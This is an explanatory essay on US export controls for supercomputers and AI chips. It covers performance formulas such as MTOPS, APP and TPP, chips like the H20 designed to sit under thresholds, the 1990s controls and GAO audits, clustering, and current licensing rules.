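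Clear boundaries are easier for students to follow and let security staff concentrate on fewer secrets. A student knows whether a project is classified, but may not know whether it falls under a risk matrix or whether a former university has been added to a list. The Energy Department's risk matrix goes against this advice because it is meant to protect research that is neither classified nor export-controlled. The department could argue that new fields such as quantum computing can become militarily important before anyone has classified them, and by then the knowledge may have spread.

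Classification is a poor way to control computing time because it protects information, and a visitor can run a weapons calculation using equations from a textbook. A centre that wants to prevent this has to know who its users are and examine some of what they run. A user's current job at a military university seems a much better warning sign than their birthplace, because it shows who might benefit from the work.

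## How do governments decide which computers are powerful enough to control?

Export rules set a performance threshold and give a formula for calculating a computer's performance, because a ban on "powerful" computers would be too vague to apply. A company shipping a computer to China can use the formula to work out whether it needs a licence, and a customs officer can check the answer.

The formula for deciding which computers to control should give high scores to machines useful for weapons or military AI, and low scores to the rest. Sellers should be able to calculate the score from a specification sheet. It should be hard for a designer to lower a product's score without making the product less useful, and the threshold shouldn't need raising every year or two.

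These aims conflict. Running a weapons simulation on a machine is the best way to find out how fast it can run one, but the result would depend on how well the software was tuned, and a seller hoping to avoid a licence would have a reason to tune it badly. The US formulas all use theoretical peak rates instead, which are easy to calculate but can be far above what a machine achieves, as LineShine's low score on the memory-heavy test showed.

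### MTOPS

In the 1990s the United States measured computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The method appears in full in the rule that abolished it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It starts with a processor's fastest rate, R, in millions of operations a second, and adjusts it for the length of the numbers, WL, in bits:

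theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

For 64-bit numbers the part in brackets equals 1, so a processor that does 500 million operations a second scores 500 MTOPS. For 32-bit numbers it equals two-thirds, so the same rate scores 333 MTOPS.

When several processors share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts for 75%. A computer with four of the 64-bit processors therefore scores

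500 + 3 × (0.75 × 500) = 1,625 MTOPS.

Processors that don't share memory can count for less than their full value, falling to 30% for each one beyond the 256th. Slow links between them can lower the percentage further.

The formula gave too much weight to operations on short numbers. It counted an 8-bit operation as 0.42 of a 64-bit one, although the 8-bit operation involves an eighth as many bits. In the late 1990s, makers of PC processors added instructions for sound and video that handle several short numbers at once. A processor that could do eight 8-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation would score 3.3 times as high for the 8-bit operations, even though they made it no better at simulating a warhead. BIS concluded that the formula could overstate a system's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

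Congress's auditors had reached a similar view in GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). They reported that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two from their MTOPS ratings, and that the measure depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate. They also said it ignored how the processors were connected, which isn't quite right. The formula did reward faster links, but only up to 20 megabytes a second, so Frontier's links, which are 5,000 times faster than that, would get no extra credit.

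### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary export control group that succeeded CoCom in 1996 and had 40 member states by 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. For each processor, the seller multiplies the operations per clock cycle by the clock rate and a weight, then adds the results for all the processors. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations a second.

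A non-vector processor that runs at 3 billion cycles a second and does four 64-bit operations in each cycle has an APP of

4 × 3 billion × 0.3 = 3.6 billion, or 0.0036 WT.

The original threshold was 0.75 WT, so a computer could have up to 208 of these processors without needing a licence on performance grounds. With vector processors of the same speed, the limit would have been 69.

The weights were meant to approximate real performance more closely without testing each machine. Vector supercomputers usually got closer to their theoretical peak on scientific programs, and American officials considered them more valuable for military work. BIS called the 0.3 weight "a rough approximation". It had considered more precise measures that included the speed of memory and links, but these were hard to define or needed data that manufacturers keep secret. APP also leaves out computers joined by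 ordinary networks, because governments had largely failed to stop buyers from linking cheap machines together.

The threshold for whole computers is now 70 WT. BIS last revised it in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Most of the rule took effect in February 2023, but the computer entry took effect in March, probably because the president must give Congress 60 days' notice before raising the level for certain countries. The new threshold still looks low compared with current hardware. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it an APP of about 20 WT, so a computer with four of them exceeds the threshold.

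APP's bigger problem is that it doesn't count the arithmetic that AI uses. Nvidia's newer B300 chip is much faster than the H100 at 8-bit operations, but Nvidia removed most of its 64-bit capability to make room for this. A server with eight B300s is one of the most powerful AI servers on the market, but it does only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Its APP is therefore 3 WT, less than a twentieth of the level at which a computer needs a licence.

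### What counts as a supercomputer in US law?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule that began the current controls on China, sets a legal definition of a supercomputer. The system must have a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and the space is enough for 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

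The volume limit distinguishes a supercomputer from the same chips spread across a country, which would usually lack fast links between them. Volume is a crude substitute for measuring the links, but an inspector can check it with a tape measure.

Each of Frontier's 77 cabinets has a peak of about 24.5 petaflops, so five of them would legally count as a supercomputer. About 1,500 H100s would also qualify. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly a thousand times that many, so the definition now includes many machines that nobody in the industry would call exceptional.

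### Total processing performance

The chip rules use total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation a neural network needs. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Data sheets already include this doubling, so in practice the seller multiplies the advertised rate by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

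Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with a footnote that this rate assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a table of numbers. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, with no skipping, which halves the rate to about 989 trillion.

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit calculation gives the same answer, because the H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations and each counts for half as much. TPP is much less easily inflated by short numbers than MTOPS was, as the credit for one operation under each formula shows:

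| Length of number | MTOPS | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

(The APP column leaves out the 0.9 and 0.3 weights.)

The proportional credit works as long as halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, but designers are now exceeding that ratio. The B300 does about three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so its 4-bit score is about 1.5 times its 8-bit score. Because only the highest result counts towards TPP, a chip that is good only at AI can also score as high as one that is good at everything. The B300 scores far above the H100, though a weapons designer who needed 64-bit arithmetic would much prefer the H100.

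### Performance density

If TPP were the only test, a designer could divide a controlled chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold of 4,800, and a buyer could order four times as many. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres (814 for the H100).

15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

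A quarter of the chip would have the same density, and the rules would still cover it. The current thresholds for data-centre chips are:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip is in a group if it meets both conditions in any one row. Splitting the H100 into ten smaller chips would put each one below 1,600 and outside the controls altogether, but the ten would then have to be made to work together as well as one large chip. The area used to calculate density includes only silicon made with the transistor designs used in advanced chips, so attaching cheap, older silicon doesn't lower the density.

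Chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This keeps most gaming cards out of the rules, but whether some chips are controlled then depends partly on how the seller markets them, which is harder to check than a clock rate.

### Chips designed to fit the thresholds

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The link speed test made sense in principle because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400, kept the TPP the same, and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with a link speed of 400 instead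 of 900.

Slower links between chips slow training by less than the drop in link speed, because chips spend only part of each step waiting for data from each other. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds on A100s, including 10 milliseconds of waiting, the slower links on A800s would raise the wait to 15 milliseconds and the step to 105, an increase of 5%. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate while the data is being sent.

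In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the 2022 rule's link test with simpler tests of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Companies had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule, and that others would stop legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rule was so complex but simplified the calculation anyway. The new thresholds covered Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips.

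Nvidia then designed the H20. It does about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second.

296 × 8 ≈ 2,370

The H20's TPP is just over 1% below the 2,400 line. Its chip has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, also below the 3.2 that would have put it in the lower group. Nvidia met both limits by disabling most of the arithmetic units on a full-sized chip. The density rule did at least make compliance expensive, because an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has 15% of the TPP.

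Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, which is too high for the consumer exemption, so the company sold China a version with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of around 4,700.

Nvidia sold what the published threshold allowed, which isn't cheating, and the government wanted chips to lose some performance to meet the threshold. But the rule works less well when a designer can comply by giving up something that the formula measures but the customer doesn't much need. Buyers can also combine thousands of H20s into the kind of machine that the chip rules were meant to prevent. At 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second each, about 4,550 H20s in one hall reach 200 petaflops and meet the legal definition of a supercomputer.

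Regulators can apply lighter rules to chips just below a threshold. The 2023 rule required sellers to notify the government before exporting certain chips in this range, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The government can also bypass its own formula. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports to China of the H20, and of any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, needed a licence. This closed the gap in the rules quickly, but Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet the published rules and could no longer sell it freely.

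### Why did memory bandwidth become a test?

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second. The H20's bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and for some work bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory (in the standard design) but does only a couple of operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. In a conversation with a single user, the most tokens each chip could produce in a second is therefore about

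H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

By this estimate the H20 is faster, though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. The advantage shrinks or disappears when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic speed also usually matters more than memory speed in training. But fast memory has become more valuable since BIS chose TPP in 2022, because models that reason at length before answering produce many tokens.

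The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The controls apply to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made bandwidth a test for whole processors. A chip still needs a licence for export to China, but the application can now get case-by-case review, rather than likely refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS didn't explain the bandwidth limit, but the H20 suggests a reason. If only TPP were limited, Nvidia or AMD could attach much faster memory to a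 chip with modest processing power and sell China an excellent machine for running models.

Another weakness of specification sheets is that the seller writes them, so the same rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and link speed. Applicants must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. BIS thus collects link speed again, though the rule sets no limit on it.

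### Where do the thresholds come from?

Officials seem to have set many of these numbers by looking at the market. In August 2000 the government chose 28,000 MTOPS as the limit for countries such as China and Russia. GAO found that the industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer to be widely available within months, and the government had set the limit slightly above that. For the original APP threshold of 0.75 WT, officials considered both American military computing and what Chinese institutions had already built from ordinary parts. The January 2026 limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS names that chip and Nvidia's H200 as examples of chips that qualify.

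There are good reasons to set thresholds this way. Requiring a licence for a computer that anyone can buy in a shop creates paperwork without stopping anyone from getting one. Military needs also don't point to an obvious threshold. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments identified 172 military applications that people had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but cautioned that these ratings were only rough indicators of what each problem required. A slower computer can often do the same calculation given more time. But a threshold chosen this way mainly reflects what a government thinks it can stop or is willing to sell, rather than the point at which a computer becomes dangerous.

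The newest threshold applies to computing that customers use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) targets data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million across sites that operate as one.

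12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Adding up the chips prevents a customer from staying under the limit by renting a few hundred in each of several linked buildings, but it doesn't account for how long the customer uses them. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s could train the 7-billion-parameter model from the allocation example in about a day and a half. In a year, they could do well over 200 times as much training without exceeding the threshold. Some proposals for supervising AI development therefore count the total operations used to train a model instead.

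## Why were the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s judged ineffective?

In the 1990s American companies could freely sell computers up to a certain performance level to countries such as China and Russia, but needed a licence for anything faster. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective because a buyer could link computers that needed no licence into a group faster than the limit. The government also had trouble keeping the limit above the speed of ordinary office machines, telling civilian buyers from military ones, and finding out what happened to computers after they left the country.

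### A limit that kept rising

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 ten years later:

| Date of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
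| January 2002 | 190,000 |

(From 1996, the figures are for countries such as China and Russia. Until August 2000 they apply only to civilian buyers there, as military buyers had a lower limit.)

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Without these increases, the rules would soon have covered nearly every computer on sale. By 2004 most new desktop machines scored 6,000–12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), about the level at which a Chinese university had needed a licence in 1996. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last increase, because a popular server with 32 of these chips scored 190,000 MTOPS. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with APP (adjusted peak performance).

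The United States also lost its formal power to block other countries' sales. CoCom members could veto each other's exports, but after the Cold War they no longer agreed on which countries to restrict, and the committee closed in 1994. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, each government decides for itself which exports to license. Members tell each other when they refuse a licence, but another member may still approve the same sale.

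This change probably mattered less for supercomputers than it might seem. Japan had been Washington's partner in the 1984 supercomputer agreement, and when Washington relaxed its limits in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit by less. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that Japan and Germany still restricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS. But foreign officials told GAO that they didn't enforce American rules on re-exporting American computers that had been exported without a licence. Such a computer could therefore go to Germany and then on to a third country. GAO couldn't establish whether this had happened.

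### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers based on factors including their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States.

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
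| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for others |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Near-total ban |

In the third tier, a company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a bank in Beijing without a licence, but not to a missile designer. The seller had to work out which kind of customer it had. This was especially hard in China, and sometimes only the US government had the necessary information.

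According to GAO, approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Most of the computers went to friendly countries, but between January 1996 and September 1997 American firms sent 77 to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

### The Stanford study and GAO's objection

The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and it is possible to control the computers.

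They looked for a limit between two bounds. The lower bound was the performance of computers that governments could no longer track because the machines were small, easy to upgrade or sold in large numbers through many dealers. They put this at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The upper bound was where important military uses began. One group of uses, in weapons research, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included detailed weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. The 1996 limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers fitted between the two bounds.

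Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By then, computers that could not be tracked would be powerful enough for both groups of military uses, and no enforceable limit would be low enough to prevent those uses. They still thought controls were viable in the short term, and recommended keeping the limit and reviewing it at least once a year.

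GAO objected in 1998 that the study offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study suggested that machines became hard to track after a certain number had been sold, but put that number anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also claimed that stopping computers from reaching hostile countries would cost too much, but didn't estimate the cost. The administration didn't follow the study consistently either. It set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, although the study had called anything below 4,000 uncontrollable, and officials couldn't explain why.

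GAO was right about the lack of evidence, but some of its findings supported the study's conclusion. One manufacturer sold computers to foreign companies that resold them to customers the manufacturer couldn't identify. Another gave the government statements from its dealers instead of from the final users. The government had little chance of finding out who had the computers if the manufacturers didn't know.

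The government had also asked Goodman's team to assess what countries such as China could do with these computers, but the team couldn't get enough information. For a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) asked American security agencies which countries could use such computers for which military purposes, but "received few answers".

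### Computers that reached military laboratories

In 1997 the government learned that American computers had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute without licences.

The Russian laboratory was Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The US government had already refused several requests to export computers to Russia for nuclear work. The laboratory then obtained 17 IBM computers by GAO's count, or 16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move the computers out of the laboratory, but only to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

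In the Chinese case, one of Sun Microsystems' Hong Kong distributors had sold a Sun computer to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. The computer was back in the United States by the end of November 1997.

The tier system had made such mistakes easier by leaving the first judgement about a customer to the seller. But Arzamas-16 was one of the best-known weapons laboratories in the world, so that sale also broke the existing rules.

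### Ten days' notice and a visit afterwards

Congress responded in November 1997 with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 1998. It required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a third-tier country. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected within ten days, the company needed a licence.

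GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that companies gave notice of 938 proposed exports from February 1998 to March 1999, and 828 went ahead without a licence. Agencies objected to 101, and the remaining nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101 licence applications that followed, officials approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales too. The system stopped 85 proposed exports, or 9%, though some buyers might have cancelled anyway.

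This procedure was more effective than the controls as a whole were judged to be. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had previously received high-performance computers without a licence, so the agencies were identifying customers that sellers had missed. Many objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which arms control officials believed had close ties to the army. But agencies could object only if they knew something about the buyer. In some cases, the exporter replaced the order with computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither notice nor a licence.

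The act also required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a third-tier country. In the first year, companies exported 390 such machines, and officials checked 104 of them, or 27%. In China, they checked one of 191. The Chinese government had refused all visits until June 1998, which ruled out checks on 105 computers. Another 82 had arrived without the Chinese certificate that the new agreement on visits required. Outside China, officials checked just over half the machines.

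All 104 completed checks were favourable, but one still in progress had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Even a completed check proved little, because an official could confirm the computer's serial number and location but could only ask what it was for. Energy Department laboratory experts told GAO that it was easy to hide how a computer was being used, and the officials who made the visits had no computer-specific training. A proper inspection would have required experts to examine the machine's internal records, which would have been expensive and intrusive.

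### The Cox Committee

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate transfers of technology to China. The committee's Republicans and Democrats approved its report unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, and the committee published a declassified version in May 1999.

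The committee found that China had evaded the computer controls and that American officials had not enforced them properly. Chinese companies' ties to the state made it hard to separate civilian from military users, and Chinese buyers were linking less powerful computers to get more performance. The committee wanted China to accept open inspections, and wanted lower limits on sales if it refused. It also wanted other countries that made powerful computers to adopt similar controls. The Clinton administration agreed inspections were necessary but thought that visiting every site would be wasteful and that no country would accept visits without notice.

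China denied acquiring American computers improperly and argued that its own machines were far faster than 2,000 MTOPS, in a reply that the Federation of American Scientists put online (FAS, 1999). GAO had reported the year before that two Chinese computer series reached about 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine, but American officials couldn't confirm it. The Chinese machines were also based on American technology, so they didn't show that China could do without American suppliers.

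### Why clusters defeated the limit

A cluster is a group of separate computers that are connected by a network and split one problem between them, much as Frontier's nodes split a weather model.

In late 2000, a laboratory in a third-tier country could buy a computer of up to 28,000 MTOPS without a licence. The fastest mass-market processors that August scored 3,000–4,000 MTOPS. A laboratory that wanted more than 28,000 MTOPS could order 40 office computers without a licence, each rated at 3,500 MTOPS, an eighth of the limit, and connect them.

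40 × 3,500 = 140,000 MTOPS

The cluster's actual performance would be lower than this total, because the computers would spend time waiting for each other's results. But even at a third of the total, the cluster would reach about 47,000 MTOPS. No single purchase would have broken the rules, and a licensing officer who saw only one of the orders would have had no reason to worry.

In December 2000 GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, from readily available parts. A Commerce Department advisory committee had given this figure in May 1999, and the Livermore weapons laboratory had confirmed it in February 2000. Linking the computers added only 10–30% to their cost. Much of the software was free on the internet, and universities around the world taught how to program such systems. Livermore's experts warned that ignoring clusters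 created "a false sense of security".

Officials at Los Alamos pointed out that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Someone had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and the archive. American laboratories paid manufacturers for software and support to automate this work, but the owner of a home-made cluster might have to do it by hand. Livermore's experts thought this would be less of a problem in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap and plentiful.

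Clusters were also unsuitable for some military work. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, extra computers don't help much. Battlefield systems may need an answer faster than the computers in a cluster can exchange results. Controls on specialised single machines could still work for these purposes, especially as the industry sold only about 300 of them a year.

GAO collected 12 ideas for improving the controls, but most didn't address clustering. The government could have restricted network switches, but factories in many countries made them. It could have rated each computer by the most processors it could hold, which would have prevented secret upgrades but not clustering. It could have attached monitoring devices to exported machines, but owners might have tampered with them, and the devices wouldn't have revealed what a program was for. GAO didn't test the ideas itself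 but recommended that a panel of experts do so. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of a comprehensive study.

GAO's evidence showed that the controls could not stop a determined buyer, but it did not show that any country had designed a weapon on a cluster. The nearest example was an Indian computing facility on the Entity List that advertised a system built from linked workstations.

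### What the controls cost, and what they protected

Computer companies complained that the controls helped their foreign rivals. In Washington Technology's *Cox Report Stokes Export Control Debate* (1999), Dan Hoydysh of the computer maker Unisys warned that American firms faced disaster because competitors were freely exporting 2,000-MTOPS machines. A few months earlier, GAO's second report titled *Export Controls* (1998) had found little sign of this. It noted that American manufacturers mostly competed with each other and had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in third-tier countries.

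The industry was more convincing when it argued that export profits paid for research that could later strengthen the American military, since the Pentagon increasingly bought commercial technology. But the market at stake was fairly small. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components to China at $780 million in 2004, about 3% of such exports worldwide. That figure leaves out any sales that the controls had discouraged, and a company might reasonably care more about China's growth than about its current orders.

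The best-known estimate of the cost of export controls comes from a 1987 National Academy of Sciences study, which predates most of these rules. The study put the direct cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. These figures covered all high-technology exports, so they are weak evidence about supercomputers. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, dismissed the panel as mostly representing business interests. That was partly fair, because the panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but a former Air Force chief of staff chaired it, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former head of the National Security Agency.

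The Pentagon estimated that if the Soviet Union could get the restricted technology, the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3–14.6 billion a year on defence to keep up. If both estimates were right, the controls roughly paid for themselves. But the Academy's panel doubted the Pentagon's figures, and the Pentagon wouldn't provide the supporting data.

The most specific evidence that the controls had a security benefit came from the Energy Department, which concluded in June 1998 that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme more than any other. They would be especially useful under a ban on nuclear tests, because simulations could partly replace explosions. India and Pakistan could also make better use of computers rated at 1,000–4,000 MTOPS after collecting data from their tests that May. A country starting its first nuclear programme would gain much less, since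 personal computers were enough for a simple design.

This was a good reason to keep powerful machines away from particular laboratories, even if the controls only delayed their work, but a weaker one for setting a limit for whole countries, because ordinary computers could already cover much of the useful performance range. The government never determined what each country could do at each performance level, so it couldn't show how much security it was getting for the sales it gave up.

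### Do AI chips have the same problems?

Clustering is still a problem, but current American rules deal with it better because they cover chips as well as finished computers. In 2000, clusters could be built from ordinary processors that anyone could buy, whereas a company that wants to link thousands of H100s today needs chips that are themselves controlled. Buyers can still combine large numbers of weaker chips, as the H20 example showed, but they need more chips, electricity and network equipment to get the same result.

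The supply of chips is also easier to control now, because it depends largely on a few American designers and one Taiwanese manufacturer. Makers of PCs and network equipment in the 1990s were spread across many countries. This advantage will shrink if Chinese companies learn to make comparable chips in large numbers.

Tracking the hardware has probably become harder. The government couldn't check 390 computers in a year, and an AI chip is much smaller than a 1990s supercomputer. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that many chips have already been smuggled. Even if inspectors found a chip in the right building, they still wouldn't know what it was being used for.

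Ordinary products, such as the RTX 4090 gaming card, are again reaching the limits. But a fixed limit may stay useful for longer in AI than it did for weapons design. A warhead simulation that needed a supercomputer in 1995 could run on cheap machines a few years later. AI developers, however, use more computing as it becomes available, so a country with older chips could still be at a disadvantage even when its chips match the best ones from a few years before.

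## What do export controls on AI chips and supercomputers require now?

In December 2026, Nvidia can sell an H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, to a German university without a licence. It needs a licence to sell one to a company in Shenzhen, and officials might grant it. If the buyer is that company's subsidiary in Singapore, officials will probably refuse the licence. BIS has revised these rules nearly every year since 2022, and some of them make sense only if you know the versions they replaced.

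### How a licence decision works

A seller first has to determine whether US law covers the item. The Export Administration Regulations apply to anything located or made in the United States and to some products made elsewhere.

The seller then looks the item up on BIS's control list, where each entry has a code. AI chips fall under 3A090, which has separate parts for the higher and lower groups described earlier. Computers that contain these chips fall under 4A090, and computers above the 70 WT threshold fall under 4A003. Most consumer goods have no entry and can be exported almost anywhere.

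The rules also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups, and the most important one for AI chips is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

An export may need a licence because of who the buyer is, even if the item and the destination raise no problem. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence for items anyone else could buy freely. Other rules cover military buyers, and for AI chips the location of the buyer's ultimate parent company's headquarters also matters.

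The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. A seller of ordinary server processors needs a licence if it knows they will go into a machine in China that meets the legal definition of a supercomputer. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this use is highly likely, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

A licence exception lets a seller that meets certain conditions export without applying for a licence. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies send controlled chips to many of the foreign firms that help develop and make them.

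If no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Depending on the kind of application, the regulations tell officials either to presume denial, which means refusing unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, or to review it case by case with no initial preference. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing which items need a licence.

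### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's leading chips, and a chip can travel from its factory to a customer in Asia without ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under American law. It covers a foreign-made chip if two things are true:

- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
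- The chip fits the description in 3A090, or is going to one of certain listed organisations.

Nearly all advanced chips pass the first test because engineers mostly design them with software from American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, and the factories depend on American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Once a chip passes both tests, a seller in Taipei must check the destination, buyer and use, just as a seller in California must.

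The rule dates from 1959 but attracted little attention until 2020, when the first Trump administration applied it to chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in breach of the rule, so using them anywhere could break American law.

Other governments dislike that the rule lets Washington forbid a sale between two foreign companies. The rule works mainly because chip factories can't run for long without American machines, spare parts and engineers. Chinese factories, and any others that want to sell to China, therefore have a good reason to replace American equipment, and the more often Washington uses the rule, the sooner it may stop working. But replacing that equipment is slow, and without the rule Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips could have gone straight to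 China in 2022.

### The first controls and the repairs

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China or to supply Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to run mass surveillance.

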